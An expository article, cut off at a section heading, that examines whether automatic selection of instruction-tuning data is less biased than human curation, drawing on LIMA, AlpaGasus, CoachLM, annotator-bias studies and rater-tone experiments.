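# Human bias in manually selected instruction data, and whether automatic selection reduces it

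## The case for selecting instruction data automatically

Instruction tuning is one of the later stages in building an assistant such as ChatGPT from a large language model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then continue a passage, but it responds poorly to requests. Developers therefore train it further on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) quotes a typical instruction from Alpaca, a widely used collection of such pairs: "correct the grammatical errors in the sentence". If the sentence is "She go to school yesterday", a good response would be "She went to school yesterday". Training on this pair makes the model more likely to produce that response when given the instruction. After training on many varied pairs, the model can also follow instructions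 that were not in its training data.

Somebody, or something, has to decide which examples the model trains on. The full collection of candidates is the pool. The selector is whatever makes the decision: a person reading examples one by one, a rule such as "drop every response under ten words", or another model. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023) gives the problem a compact form that several later papers reuse. A strategy π picks a subset S of m examples from a pool X. The number m is the data budget, since the computing cost of training grows with it. Developers tune a model on S, measure its performance Q, and look for the strategy that makes Q as high as possible:

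π* = arg max Q(S), where S = π(X) and S holds m examples

This expression has no term for bias. Lv, Xia and Huang (2024), whose *CodeACT* method selects programming examples, point out that the test data determine Q. A selector can therefore do very well by this standard while discarding whole kinds of request, if the tests don't include them.

### Writing, rating and choosing

People do three jobs in making instruction data, which the literature tends to group together as "curation" or "annotation". The first is writing examples. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote both the prompts and the responses for Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), they could consult Wikipedia but were advised to avoid other web sources and generative AI. The second job is rating, or giving a score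 to an existing example. The third is choosing which examples stay in the training set.

A single project can involve selecting, rating and writing. Liu and colleagues had 17 language experts review 6,000 pairs drawn at random from Alpaca. The experts set 1,088 aside as unsuitable, judged the rest against written criteria, and rewrote 2,301 of them. Each step could introduce a different slant. A writer has favourite topics and turns of phrase, a rater may like long or polite answers, and a selector has some idea of what belongs in the set.

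Automating one of these jobs leaves the others unchanged. *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (2023) distinguishes manual selection, generation of examples by a closed model such as GPT-4, and automatic selection from an existing pool. Generating examples removes most of the human writing but doesn't determine who chooses among them. Conversely, an automatic selector working on Dolly can only pick from what the employees wrote, which carries their slant. Evidence that human writers are biased is therefore weak evidence of bias in human selectors, though papers often treat it as conclusive.

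### How selection became a question

Early instruction data came largely from human work. Some teams wrote examples from scratch, and others converted existing research datasets. P3, for instance, uses 2,052 templates to turn classification and question-answering items from 170 datasets into ordinary requests with answers. Researchers then found that a language model could produce the examples. In Self-Instruct, a model generates new instructions and responses from a few seed tasks. A Stanford group used this technique with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to make Alpaca, which has 52,002 examples.

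The quality was uneven. The experts in the *CoachLM* project set aside the unsuitable pairs and found deficiencies in 46.8% of the rest, including incomplete or irrelevant responses and instructions that nobody could carry out. Liu and colleagues also had ChatGPT grade the accuracy of Alpaca's responses from 0 to 5, and only 17.7% scored above 4.5. A team with 52,000 cheap examples of this quality has good reason to throw most of them away, unlike a team that has paid people to write every example.

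LIMA, a training set from 2023, has only 1,000 examples, some written for the purpose and the others picked by hand from question-and-answer websites. Models tuned on it followed instructions remarkably well and adapted to tasks outside the set. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that a model acquires its knowledge of the world in pretraining, so tuning needs only a small amount of good data. If a thousand examples can be enough, it is important to choose the right ones.

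LIMA is an odd basis for a case against human selectors, since humans selected its data. In *RICo*, an automatic selection method, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite LIMA for the finding that manual selection can give better performance with less computation, then open their next paragraph by calling manual selection "costly and impractical". Both statements may well be true. Picking a thousand examples by hand is feasible, but *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) notes that deployed models often train on hundreds of thousands to millions of examples, and no small team can read a pool of that size. That seems a better reason for automation than the LIMA result, although the same paper finds that many automatic methods do worse than random selection when picking large sets from large pools.

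### The argument and its premises

Put in full, the argument for automatic selection has four premises:

1. Manual selection is costly.
2. Manual selection introduces human bias.
3. Automatic selection is cheaper.
4. Automatic selection is less biased.

So developers should automate selection.

Papers usually state the first two premises and leave the others to the reader. Wang and colleagues, whose survey the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2025, write, "Manual instruction data selection often involves high costs and introduces human bias." They immediately conclude that automated methods have become crucial, but that conclusion also needs premises 3 and 4. Human bias is a reason to replace people only if the replacement is less biased, by the same measure and on the same pool. The survey also leaves the cost of automatic selection unsettled, since a few lines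 later it lists reducing the cost of the selection process among the open challenges.

The case for automatic selection can also rest on cost alone. If automatic selectors choose about as well as people do and cost much less, premises 1 and 3 support the conclusion without the claims about bias. *MIG* (2025), which presents another selection method, criticises manual curation only for the time and labour it takes. In the newest version of the argument, *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that developers must inspect data and write rules by hand for each new application, "a tedious and error-prone process". Such a process is not necessarily biased, because mistakes can lower the quality of a training set without skewing it in one direction.

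The later sections test each premise in turn. Premise 2 needs a closer look first, because so many papers state it as common knowledge.

### Where the bias premise comes from

Wang and colleagues cite no source and give no data for their sentence. They are more careful elsewhere in the survey, where they say that hand-curated sets such as LIMA and Dolly reach higher quality through meticulous human selection but are "potentially influenced by human biases". That passage wrongly describes Dolly as a product of selection, since employees wrote its examples.

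Much the same sentence appears in *CodeACT*, where Lv and colleagues describe manual curation as "not only costly but also susceptible to subjective bias", again without a source. *Data-efficient LLM Fine-tuning for Code Generation* (Lv, Xia and Huang, 2025) repeats it with "prone" in place of "susceptible". The same three people carried the sentence over from one related-work section to the next, so the two papers don't count as independent support for the claim.

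In *ProDS*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite "Liu et al., 2024b" for the claim that "the manual annotation process can inevitably introduce human bias". The claim concerns annotation, and they use it to explain why researchers turned to examples generated by language models, which changed how the data is written. They also say that generated sets contain more of the models' own characteristics, which comes close to admitting that one bias has replaced another.

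Their reference list identifies "Liu et al., 2024b" as the conference version of *CoachLM*, which does not measure human bias. *CoachLM* presents a model that learns from expert revisions how to repair poor instruction pairs, and it discusses expert bias only as a risk to guard against. Raters had to score each quality separately so that, for example, a factual mistake would not lower the relevance score. The project also set no minimum amount of rewriting, to avoid distorting the experts' work. Liu and colleagues report bias as an established fact only in machines. They mention that GPT-4's verdicts on two competing answers show biases when the answers swap places, and that an earlier filter built on ChatGPT had removed so many of Alpaca's coding examples that the resulting model was relatively weak at coding.

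*CoachLM* reports what looks like selector bias, though it doesn't describe it that way. Of the 1,088 pairs that the experts set aside, 27.7% were excluded as too specialised, such as a request for the chords of an E minor scale. Another 8.2% were poems and lyrics that would have taken too much rewriting. Roughly 390 pairs were therefore excluded for reasons that had more to do with the reviewers' skills and workload than with the merits of the examples. A panel with a few musicians on it would presumably have excluded different ones. This is weak evidence for premise 2, because the excluded pairs went back into the final training set to keep the comparison fair, and there is no second panel or automatic selector to compare with the first panel.

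*CoachLM* does provide evidence about labor and data quality. Examining the 6,000 pairs took 129 person-days, but that figure includes the rewriting and so overstates the labor needed for selection alone. Merging the experts' revisions back into Alpaca raised the tuned model's win rates by 8.4% on average, which is evidence that their work was useful. *ProDS* therefore makes a claim about bias but cites a paper about labor and quality. Premise 2 is plausible and may still be true, but it needs support from another source.

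### The charge turned on automatic methods

Yang and colleagues accept that human bias is a problem and find it in the automatic selectors. Many of these score examples by features that a researcher has picked, such as properties of the text or the difficulty of the instruction. They argue that such scores "can introduce human inductive bias into the selection process". In machine learning, inductive bias means the assumptions that any method needs in order to generalise beyond its data. *Human* inductive bias is the part that comes from the designer's beliefs about what a good example looks like. For example, a designer who believes that hard instructions teach a model more than easy ones might write a program to keep the hardest tenth of the pool. That belief would then determine which examples are kept, even though no person reads any of them.

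*CodeACT* relies on a measure of difficulty that compares how well a model predicts a response with and without the instruction. Lv and colleagues call this a "purely statistical measure" that allows an objective evaluation, while Yang and colleagues list it among the hand-made rules that let human assumptions in. These descriptions are compatible, because calculating the score involves nobody's opinion but deciding that a high score makes an example worth keeping does. That decision is open to doubt, since the examples that Yang and colleagues' own method preferred were harder than the pool on average but avoided the extremes. The score also depends on which model does the predicting, as Lv and colleagues acknowledge when they note that different models produce different distributions of scores.

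RICo measures an example's effect on a model by placing it in front of a test question and checking whether the model predicts the right answer better than it does after meaningless text of the same length. The RICo paper says that methods of this kind reduce "both human bias and computational cost". The comparison is with other automatic methods, not with human selectors, so the quote does not state premises 3 and 4, although it sounds as if it does. With 15% of Alpaca, a model tuned on RICo's choices averaged 43.37 on a set of benchmarks, against 40.52 for a random selection of the same size. This is a gain in performance, but the experiments did not measure human bias before and after selection.

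RICo also still depends on human choices. Its test questions come from an assessment set of 1,020 examples, which Yang and colleagues drew at random from three collections they chose, and each question carries equal weight. This set determines what counts as a useful example. One of the collections is Dolly, so any slant in the prompts that Databricks employees wrote becomes part of that standard. Zhou and colleagues want to automate the rule-making as well, with an agent that builds a selection strategy from a description of the data needed, but a user still has to write that description.

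An automatic selector can go wrong for reasons other than its designer's beliefs. Where most examples in the pool resemble one another, it can favour the majority without anyone intending it. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026), which introduces its own selector, warns that selection "could over-represent dominant clusters and under-sample minority phenomena", potentially reducing fairness. Its method tries to limit this by giving less weight to directions that the chosen examples already cover.

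## What counts as bias in a selected dataset

The statement "manual selection introduces human bias" can be an accusation, as in everyday speech, or a description, as in statistics. Danks and London (2017) argue in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that switching between these two meanings has confused debates about algorithms. They use "bias" in an older, neutral sense, to mean "deviation from a standard". The standard can be statistical, such as the true average of a population, or moral.

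The natural standard for a training set is a target distribution, the mix of requests and responses that the set ought to represent. A selected set is biased if it departs from that mix systematically, so that the same selector would skew a selection from a similar pool in the same direction. *Bias (statistical)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, notes that statistical bias can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent. For example, if a reviewer skips chemistry questions because the answers are hard to check, the set is as biased as if the reviewer had skipped them out of dislike for chemistry.

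### The target has to come first

A claim that a dataset is biased can be tested only if it names a target to compare the dataset with. If 1% of a training set is about programming, that is too little for a general assistant whose users ask about code in a tenth of their requests, but probably too much for a cooking assistant.

Teams that select data choose very different targets. *Rethinking Data Selection as Distribution Matching on Semantic Manifolds* (2026) takes the pool itself as the target. Its method, QMAC, turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It then searches for a subset whose embeddings have the same spread as the pool's, while also rewarding high quality scores. To compare the two spreads, QMAC uses characteristic functions. For n embeddings x and a frequency t, the function is

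φ(t) = (1/n) Σ exp(i⟨t, x⟩)

A distribution's characteristic function at a given frequency is roughly the average height of a wave of that frequency, measured at the examples' positions. If these averages match for two distributions at every frequency, the distributions are identical, so the squared differences at many random frequencies measure how far a subset is from the target. Differences at low frequencies mostly reflect missing kinds of task, while those at high frequencies mostly reflect noise.

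The paper doesn't stick to this target, though. It plots several subsets of a pool of image-and-text examples and finds that a random subset roughly mirrors the pool. It then faults that subset for carrying over the pool's "structural bias", meaning uneven density and a sparse ring around the edge, and praises QMAC's subset for being more even than the pool that QMAC is supposed to match. The target has changed from the pool's own mix to an even spread.

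*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) chose something close to an even spread from the start. It took 400 of its 1,000 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of 179 question-and-answer communities, the most popular of which is about programming. Half came from 75 science and technology communities and half from 99 others. Within each half, examples were sampled with a "temperature" of 3, which reduces the effect of differences in community size. Under the usual formula, a community's chance of selection is proportional to the cube root of its size, so a community a thousand times larger than another supplies only ten times as many examples. The result under-represents programming if the standard is Stack Exchange as a whole, but not if the standard is a varied set.

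Selectors also have to state the target mix before they start. Otherwise they can defend any result by saying afterwards that it was the mix they wanted.

### Measuring bias with keep rates

Suppose a group g, such as programming examples, makes up a share p(g) of the pool. The selector keeps a fraction r(g) of the group and a fraction r of the whole pool. The group's share of the selected set is then

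p(g) · r(g) / r

From a pool of N examples, the selector keeps p(g)·r(g)·N from the group and r·N overall, so the group's share of the selected data is p(g)·r(g)/r. Whether that share grows or shrinks depends only on r(g)/r. A selector that throws away 99% of the pool leaves the mix unchanged if it throws away 99% of every group.

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the counts needed for this calculation. Its ChatGPT-based filter kept 9,229 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples (17.7%), but only 85 of the 718 coding examples (11.8%). The ratio of these rates is 0.67, so coding lost a third of its share of the data, falling from 1.38% to 0.92%. The paper reports rejection rates instead, 88.16% for coding and 82.25% overall, which make the difference look smaller. The counts are rough because they come from a search for the names of four programming languages, which could match a question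 about pet pythons and would miss a database query in SQL.

If the target mix differs from the pool's, equal keep rates are no longer ideal. To make coding 5% of a set of this size, a selector would have to keep about 461 of the 718 coding examples, or 64%. Neither a person nor a program could reach a target of 10%, because the pool has too few coding examples; keeping all of them would only bring the share to 7.8%.

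### Noise, preference and social bias

Any sample will differ a little from its target by chance. NIST's *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes bias as a systematic distortion of representativeness, unlike random error, which "balances out on the average". A random draw of 9,229 examples from Alpaca would contain about 127 coding examples, with a standard deviation of about 10. The AlpaGasus filter kept 85, which is four standard deviations short, so chance is not a credible explanation. A random draw of 500 would contain only about 7 coding examples, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so chance could easily explain a shortfall of one third. Bias is therefore hard to demonstrate in a small hand-picked set, even where it exists.

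A deliberate preference is not bias if it is part of the target, as when a company says it wants polite answers and selects for them. The preference can still have side effects. Answers about code may be more curt than answers about etiquette, in which case a politeness filter could remove a lot of code without anyone intending it. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) warns of a similar effect with a filter based on response ratio, which may favour examples dense in answer text over short answers that are correct and useful.

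*The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), a survey of bias in databases of facts, defines social bias as a systematic and unfairly discriminating deviation in how a model or dataset represents members of some social groups compared with others. Social bias and selector bias can each occur without the other. The missing code in AlpaGasus, for example, reflects selector bias but does no obvious injustice to anyone. Conversely, a training set that matches its target exactly could still teach a model stereotypes if the target contains them. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) argues more generally that an algorithm can reinforce existing inequalities by reproducing them accurately.

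*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects that definitions of bias as a departure from the truth leave out both the harm and the social conditions behind it. This is a fair criticism of the keep-rate formula, which treats a low keep rate for Nigerian English the same as one for limericks, though the first could do much more harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas, Daumé and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language processing and found that their motivations were often vague and that their measurements fitted those motivations poorly. It recommends that researchers say which behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

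In *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of selection methods for instruction data, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024) observe that most methods don't account for bias or fairness, and that existing studies don't evaluate how selection affects either. So at the time, there was little or no experimental support for the idea that automatic selection reduces social bias.

### Slants that cancel out and slants that don't

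Suppose ten people each choose a tenth of a training set, and one keeps too much history while another keeps too little. If their slants are independent and have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the slant of the combined set is the average of the ten, with a standard deviation of 6/√10, or about 1.9 points. But if all ten favour long answers by 4 points, so does the combined set, and adding more people with the same slant would not reduce it.

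Real groups of selectors probably fall somewhere in between. They may share an employer, a set of guidelines or a first language. If half the variance in their slants comes from something they have in common, averaging over ten people lowers the standard deviation only from 6 points to 4.4, and averaging over a hundred lowers it to 4.3. *Biases in Data Science Lifecycle* (Ho and Beyan, 2020) recommends comparing results from several instruments or observers, because collecting more data doesn't remove a systematic measurement error. This works only if the observers don't all make the same error.

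A shared slant is especially hard to notice if the test data have it too. For LIMA, one group of authors wrote training prompts and another wrote test prompts. Zhou, Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the groups had been in contact beforehand, which left "certain shared priors" in the data. A model could therefore do well on the test partly because people with similar ideas had written both sets of prompts.

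Automatic scoring can give many datasets roughly the same slant when teams use the same scoring model and prompt. Running the model repeatedly will only average out its random variation. If each team hired its own reviewers instead, their datasets would be more likely to err in different directions. But a scoring model's consistent slant is easier to correct than a person's, which may change from one afternoon to the next. Once a team knows that a model keeps coding examples at two-thirds of the overall rate, it can set a quota for coding, and other teams with similar pools can do the same.

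### Some hard cases

If most examples in a pool concern life in the United States, most of a random sample from it will too. The sample is unbiased if the target is the pool, but biased if the target is the requests of users worldwide. In the second case, the bias came from the people who wrote or collected the pool, not from the selector, which kept every group at the same rate. Changing the selector may therefore be the wrong fix.

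A filter that removes wrong answers is harder to classify. Suppose a pool has 1,000 maths examples and 1,000 cooking examples, and 40% of the maths answers and 10% of the cooking answers are wrong. A perfect filter keeps 600 maths examples and 900 cooking examples, so maths falls from 50% of the data to 40%. The filter is biased if the target is the pool's mix of topics, but not if the target is the pool's correct answers. A team that wants both correct answers and an even split can drop 300 of the remaining cooking examples or repair 300 of the wrong maths answers.

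AlpaGasus may be a case of this. ChatGPT may underrate good code, or Alpaca's coding answers may be worse than the rest, and the published counts fit either explanation. To find out, programmers could check the 718 coding examples for correctness, and other reviewers could check a sample of the rest. If ChatGPT kept correct code as often as it kept other correct answers, the filter was working and the pool was short of good code.

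LIMA is another hard case. It used an automatic rule to remove Stack Exchange answers with first-person words such as "I" and "my", because the target was the style of a helpful assistant. That preference is reasonable, since an assistant has no personal experience of things like parenting or travel. But people probably write in the first person more often about those topics than about algebra, so the rule could reduce their share of the dataset. Even with a fixed quota for each topic, the rule could replace advice from experience with impersonal advice. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether the target covers content as well as style. The selection was also neither purely human nor purely automatic, since people chose the preference and a program applied it.

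### Whether less bias is better

The argument for automatic selection assumes that a less biased training set is a better one. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, studied this assumption for simple statistical models and concluded that restricting selection to unbiased methods is "unnecessary and sometimes harmful".

"Unbiased" has a technical meaning in their paper. The selector keeps example i with probability π(i), and the training procedure gives each kept example a weight w(i). Selection is unbiased if every example's expected weight is 1, which is the case when

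w(i) = 1 / π(i)

If each selected example is weighted by the inverse of its probability of being kept, an example with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. On average, the weighted loss on the selected examples then equals the loss on the whole pool, even if keep rates differ between groups. Random sampling is unbiased in this sense because all examples have the same probability and the same weight. A method that trains on the highest-scoring examples with equal weight is biased.

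Bias can help, for example, when estimating the slope of a line through zero from noisy points. Points far from zero determine the slope much better than points close to it, so a selector that keeps only the far points is biased but does well. An unbiased selector can also favour the far points, but must then give them less weight, which undoes much of the benefit. If the points are evenly spread and the selector keeps a tenth of them, the biased selector has about half the squared error of the best unbiased one, according to a formula derived by Kolossov and colleagues. In another of their examples, where distant points are rare and the budget is very small, the unbiased selector does worse by a factor of more than 30. They prove that this factor can be arbitrarily large.

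In another experiment, a model learned to detect whether a street photograph contained a car. Biased selection, which favoured uncertain cases without reweighting them, often gave a lower test error than unbiased selection.

These results hold only if the test data come from the same distribution as the pool and selection doesn't change which solution is best. In the straight-line example, the near and far points follow the same line, so leaving out the near ones reduces precision only slightly. If the line bent near zero, a line fitted to the far points would be wrong there, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Instruction tuning seems closer to the bent line, since there is no guarantee that a model tuned on recipes and letters will write good Python. Language models are also far more complicated than the regression models in the paper.

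In AlpaGasus, Chen and colleagues attribute their model's relatively weak coding to the loss of coding examples. But on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smaller of their two models scored 12.20%, against 11.59% for a model tuned on a random set of the same size. This difference of one problem doesn't show that the filter improved coding, but it suggests that losing about 40 coding examples did little damage.

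Low average error, the theory's standard for a selector, does not justify social bias either. The average weights each group by its size. Suppose selection raises the error rate from 10% to 30% for a group that makes up 1% of the data, and lowers it by half a percentage point for everyone else. Average error falls by about 0.3 points, so the selector looks like an improvement. Stereotypes in the pool will also appear in the test data, so a model that reproduces them will score well.

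If a selected dataset's mix differs from the pool's, the difference is therefore a problem only if it makes the training set a worse match for what users need or if it harms people. Keep rates alone can't establish either.

### Random sampling

A team can also draw its training set at random instead of using people or scoring programs to select it, though this option is usually left out of the comparison. Random selection takes a line of code, costs almost nothing, and adds no selector bias, because every example has the same chance of being kept.

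Random selection adds noise, which affects small groups much more than large ones. In a random draw of 9,229 examples from Alpaca, coding would typically make up between 1.27% and 1.49% of the set, close to its share of the pool. A kind of request with only five examples in the pool would have a 38% chance of being left out. Drawing a fixed number at random from each category prevents this and lets a team aim for a different mix from the pool's, but someone still has to choose the categories and the numbers.

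The more serious weakness of random sampling is that it doesn't improve the quality of the data. If 30% of the answers in a pool are wrong, about 30% of those in the sample will be too. A person or a scoring program can lower that share, but may also slant the sample.

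## Evidence of bias in human writing, rating and selection

LIMA is a sensible place to start testing premise 2, the claim that manual selection introduces human bias. Papers often treat it as the model of careful human curation, and Zhou and colleagues describe in detail how they built it. The 1,000 examples came from five sources:

| Source | Examples | Who or what chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 | Visitors' votes, written rules and random sampling |
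| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | Random sampling within 19 categories |
| Reddit, a discussion site (short stories and poems) | 150 | People, from the most popular posts |
| Natural Instructions, a research collection of language tasks | 50 | People chose the tasks, chance the examples |
| The LIMA team | 200 | The team wrote them for the set |

Much of LIMA's "manual" set was not picked by hand. For Stack Exchange, LIMA took the highest-scoring questions in each community that made sense from the title alone, then the top answer to each. The answer needed a score of at least 10 and a length of 1,200 to 4,096 characters, and it couldn't use the first person or refer to other answers. A short script could apply all of these rules. People read and picked individual examples only for the Reddit portion, which is 15% of the set, so LIMA is weak evidence about human selectors.

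Human preferences still shaped the rest. The minimum of 1,200 characters, roughly 200 words, excludes every short answer, even to questions that need only a sentence. The votes reflected the tastes of the sites' visitors. On Reddit, jokes and sarcasm often get more votes than helpful replies, so Zhou and colleagues picked the Reddit examples by hand. In this case, people stepped in to correct a slant in an automatic signal, the reverse of what we would expect from premise 2.

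Bias could most easily have entered through the 200 examples that the team wrote. The writers based prompts on their own interests or those of their friends, and they all worked at Meta or one of three universities. They also aimed for a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. In a footnote, the team admits to "shared priors" between these writers and the other members, who wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts. But nobody compared the prompts with a target distribution, so the paper shows how annotator bias could have arisen but doesn't measure it.

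### Who writes and rates the data

Other human-made sets also come from particular groups of people. Everyone who wrote for Dolly worked for the same software company. OpenAssistant was far more open. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings. But a small number of very active users wrote a large part of the data, and most of it is in English and Spanish. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the English to the project's origins in an English-speaking programming community, and the Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish machine learning.

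The project also surveyed its contributors through its chat server. The 270 who replied were mostly men, with varied levels of education and experience with AI. They were about 2% of the volunteers, and people who follow the chat server are probably not typical of all contributors.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write responses and rank the model's outputs for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports the results of a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. About half of the respondents were Southeast Asian, roughly three quarters were under 35, and 89% had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. The 21 labellers who answered a survey for OpenAI's earlier project on summaries were more likely to be White and American,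 according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The raters for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and 81% were White.

These figures show that recruitment varies widely, but not that it changes the data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training from human feedback, partly attributes the Western slant of language models' opinions to a lack of annotators from diverse groups. That is plausible, but the slant could also come from pretraining text. To separate these causes, a team would have to give the same examples to different groups of annotators and compare the results.

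The InstructGPT project did something similar, though without grouping people by background. The researchers divided their labellers into five groups and trained a reward model, which predicts the response that people will prefer, on the rankings of four groups at a time. It predicted those four groups' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the fifth group's with 69.6%. The 2.8-point gap suggests that labellers' individual slants had only a small effect. The test couldn't detect slants that all five groups shared, however, and there were reasons to expect some. The labellers came through the same two agencies and followed the same instructions, and OpenAI had screened them partly for how well their rankings agreed with the researchers' own.

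### Writers leave traces

Stronger evidence about writers comes from older datasets for testing language understanding, whose creators paid people online to write thousands of questions. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), Geva, Goldberg and Berant studied three of these datasets using BERT, an early language model. They first added a code to each example identifying its writer. This raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy also rose on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, but chance could explain the increase.

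A writer's identity contains no information about science, so the model's gain from being given it must come from habits in how that person writes right and wrong answers, such as making the right answer the longest. The model could also often identify the writer from the text alone. For the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, its scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

Geva and colleagues then tested the model on questions by people whose work was not in its training data. They ran this test five times on OpenBookQA, each time holding out five people who had written few questions. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Each held-out set had only about 45 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise, but accuracy was lower in all five tests. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

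To test whether some writers simply ask harder questions, the researchers took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that person's questions from the test set into the training set, keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If the questions had been hard in themselves, a few samples of the writer's style should not have made them so much easier. Accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. MNLI has 380 writers and about 400,000 examples, with the work spread more evenly, whereas one person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

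This is good evidence of annotator bias, and the cause may be relevant to instruction data, since OpenAssistant also depended heavily on a few people. The harm may differ, though, because a model that answers multiple-choice questions can use a writer's habits as a shortcut, while one that learns to write responses is more likely to pick up those habits.

### The instructions can cause the slant

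A dataset's writers may also share a slant because they all read the same instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the guidelines for 14 datasets of this kind. Guidelines usually include a few sample questions, and the researchers looked for the most common wording pattern among them. On average, 72.7% of the samples followed that pattern, as did 60.5% of the questions people then wrote. For example, in one set of questions about how long events last, all the samples began with "how long", as did 87.6% of the resulting questions in the test set, although wording such as "for how much time" would have tested the same skill.

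A shared pattern could just reflect the natural way to ask about something. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples in the guidelines. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions when the guidelines included samples and in 38% when they didn't. For the other task, "what is the name" fell from 32% with samples to 8% without. Only ten people took part, each writing five questions per task, but the differences are large. Some of the repetition in the original dataset was natural rather than bias, since 38% of the questions used "how long" even without samples.

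This finding complicates premise 2. The bias was human, but it came from the few researchers who wrote the guidelines. Hiring more writers would not have reduced it, because they would all have read the same examples. An automatic method has the same weakness if it depends on a human-written prompt, particularly one with a few examples. Parmar and colleagues add that some instruction datasets include these guidelines as training instructions, so a model can be trained on the examples directly.

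### Raters trust a confident tone

Raters have weaknesses too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a response's tone affects how many mistakes people find in it. They asked several language models to summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions that made some responses cautious and others assertive. Paid online workers then marked the errors, following guidelines to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

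| Tone | Factual errors, according to workers | Factual errors, according to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers and the workers ranked the tones in opposite orders for factual errors, with the researchers finding the most in assertive responses and the workers finding the fewest there. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. These figures exclude refusals, which were much more common among the cautious responses. The researchers acknowledge that their own judgements may also be imperfect, but those judgements would have to be very wrong to explain a gap this large.

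Suppose a team used these workers to remove factual errors from a pool with equal numbers of cautious and assertive responses. The workers would keep 92.9% of the cautious responses and 97.8% of the assertive ones, raising the assertive share from 50% to 51.3%. A filter that applied the researchers' error rates would keep 87.5% of the cautious responses and 75.4% of the assertive ones, lowering the assertive share to 46.3%. The workers' set would be almost balanced by tone, but at least 22% of its assertive responses would contain a factual error, which a team could not detect from the keep rates alone.

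Hosking and colleagues found other signs that raters rely on general impressions. In some trials, they showed workers a response to a different prompt. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also judged it less factual, although its facts were no less true. When a separate group gave overall quality scores, a refusal to answer lowered the score far more than a factual error did. People also preferred longer responses, up to the point where the text began to repeat itself.

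Haste may explain some of this. The workers received 60 pence per pair of responses, and typical earnings of more than £13 an hour imply that they spent under three minutes checking each pair for several kinds of error. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, a position paper, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that data platforms encourage such shortcuts by splitting work into small paid tasks. They also point out that some paid workers now use language models to work faster, in which case "human" ratings may also carry a model's preferences.

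### Agreement is not accuracy

Papers often report agreement between raters as a sign of quality. For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two model responses, then scored agreement between pairs of judges. A pair received one point for the same verdict, half a point if only one judge called a tie, and nothing otherwise. Agreement was 82% between two online workers, 81% between a worker and a member of the LIMA team, and 78% between two members of the team. GPT-4's agreement was 78% with the workers and 79% with the team.

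These figures suggest that GPT-4 could replace a person on this task without changing the results much. They all come from the same 50 comparisons, so each has a standard error of 5 or 6 points, which is too large to show that the workers were more consistent than the researchers, or that GPT-4 was less consistent than either. Agreement also doesn't show that the judgments were right, because judges who all like long answers will agree with one another when they choose the longer one.

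Workers can agree with each other because they overlook the same mistakes, as Hosking and colleagues' data illustrate. In a first round without the changes of tone, their workers reached a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.64 on factual errors, which the researchers considered good. Yet workers recruited in the same way missed most of the factual errors in the normal and assertive responses of the later experiment.

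Screening raters for agreement can make bias worse. According to *RLHF Deciphered*, projects commonly keep only raters who often agree with experts. This removes careless raters, but also careful ones who disagree with the experts. Screening also does not necessarily make raters agree more with each other. InstructGPT's screened labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group that OpenAI hired without the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time.

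Low agreement doesn't prove bias. Two people may disagree because one was tired, which adds noise, or because the question has no single right answer. Hosking and colleagues cite research on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, where disagreement can indicate that an example is complex. Discarding examples people disagree on would then remove complex ones along with poor ones.

### People deciding what to keep

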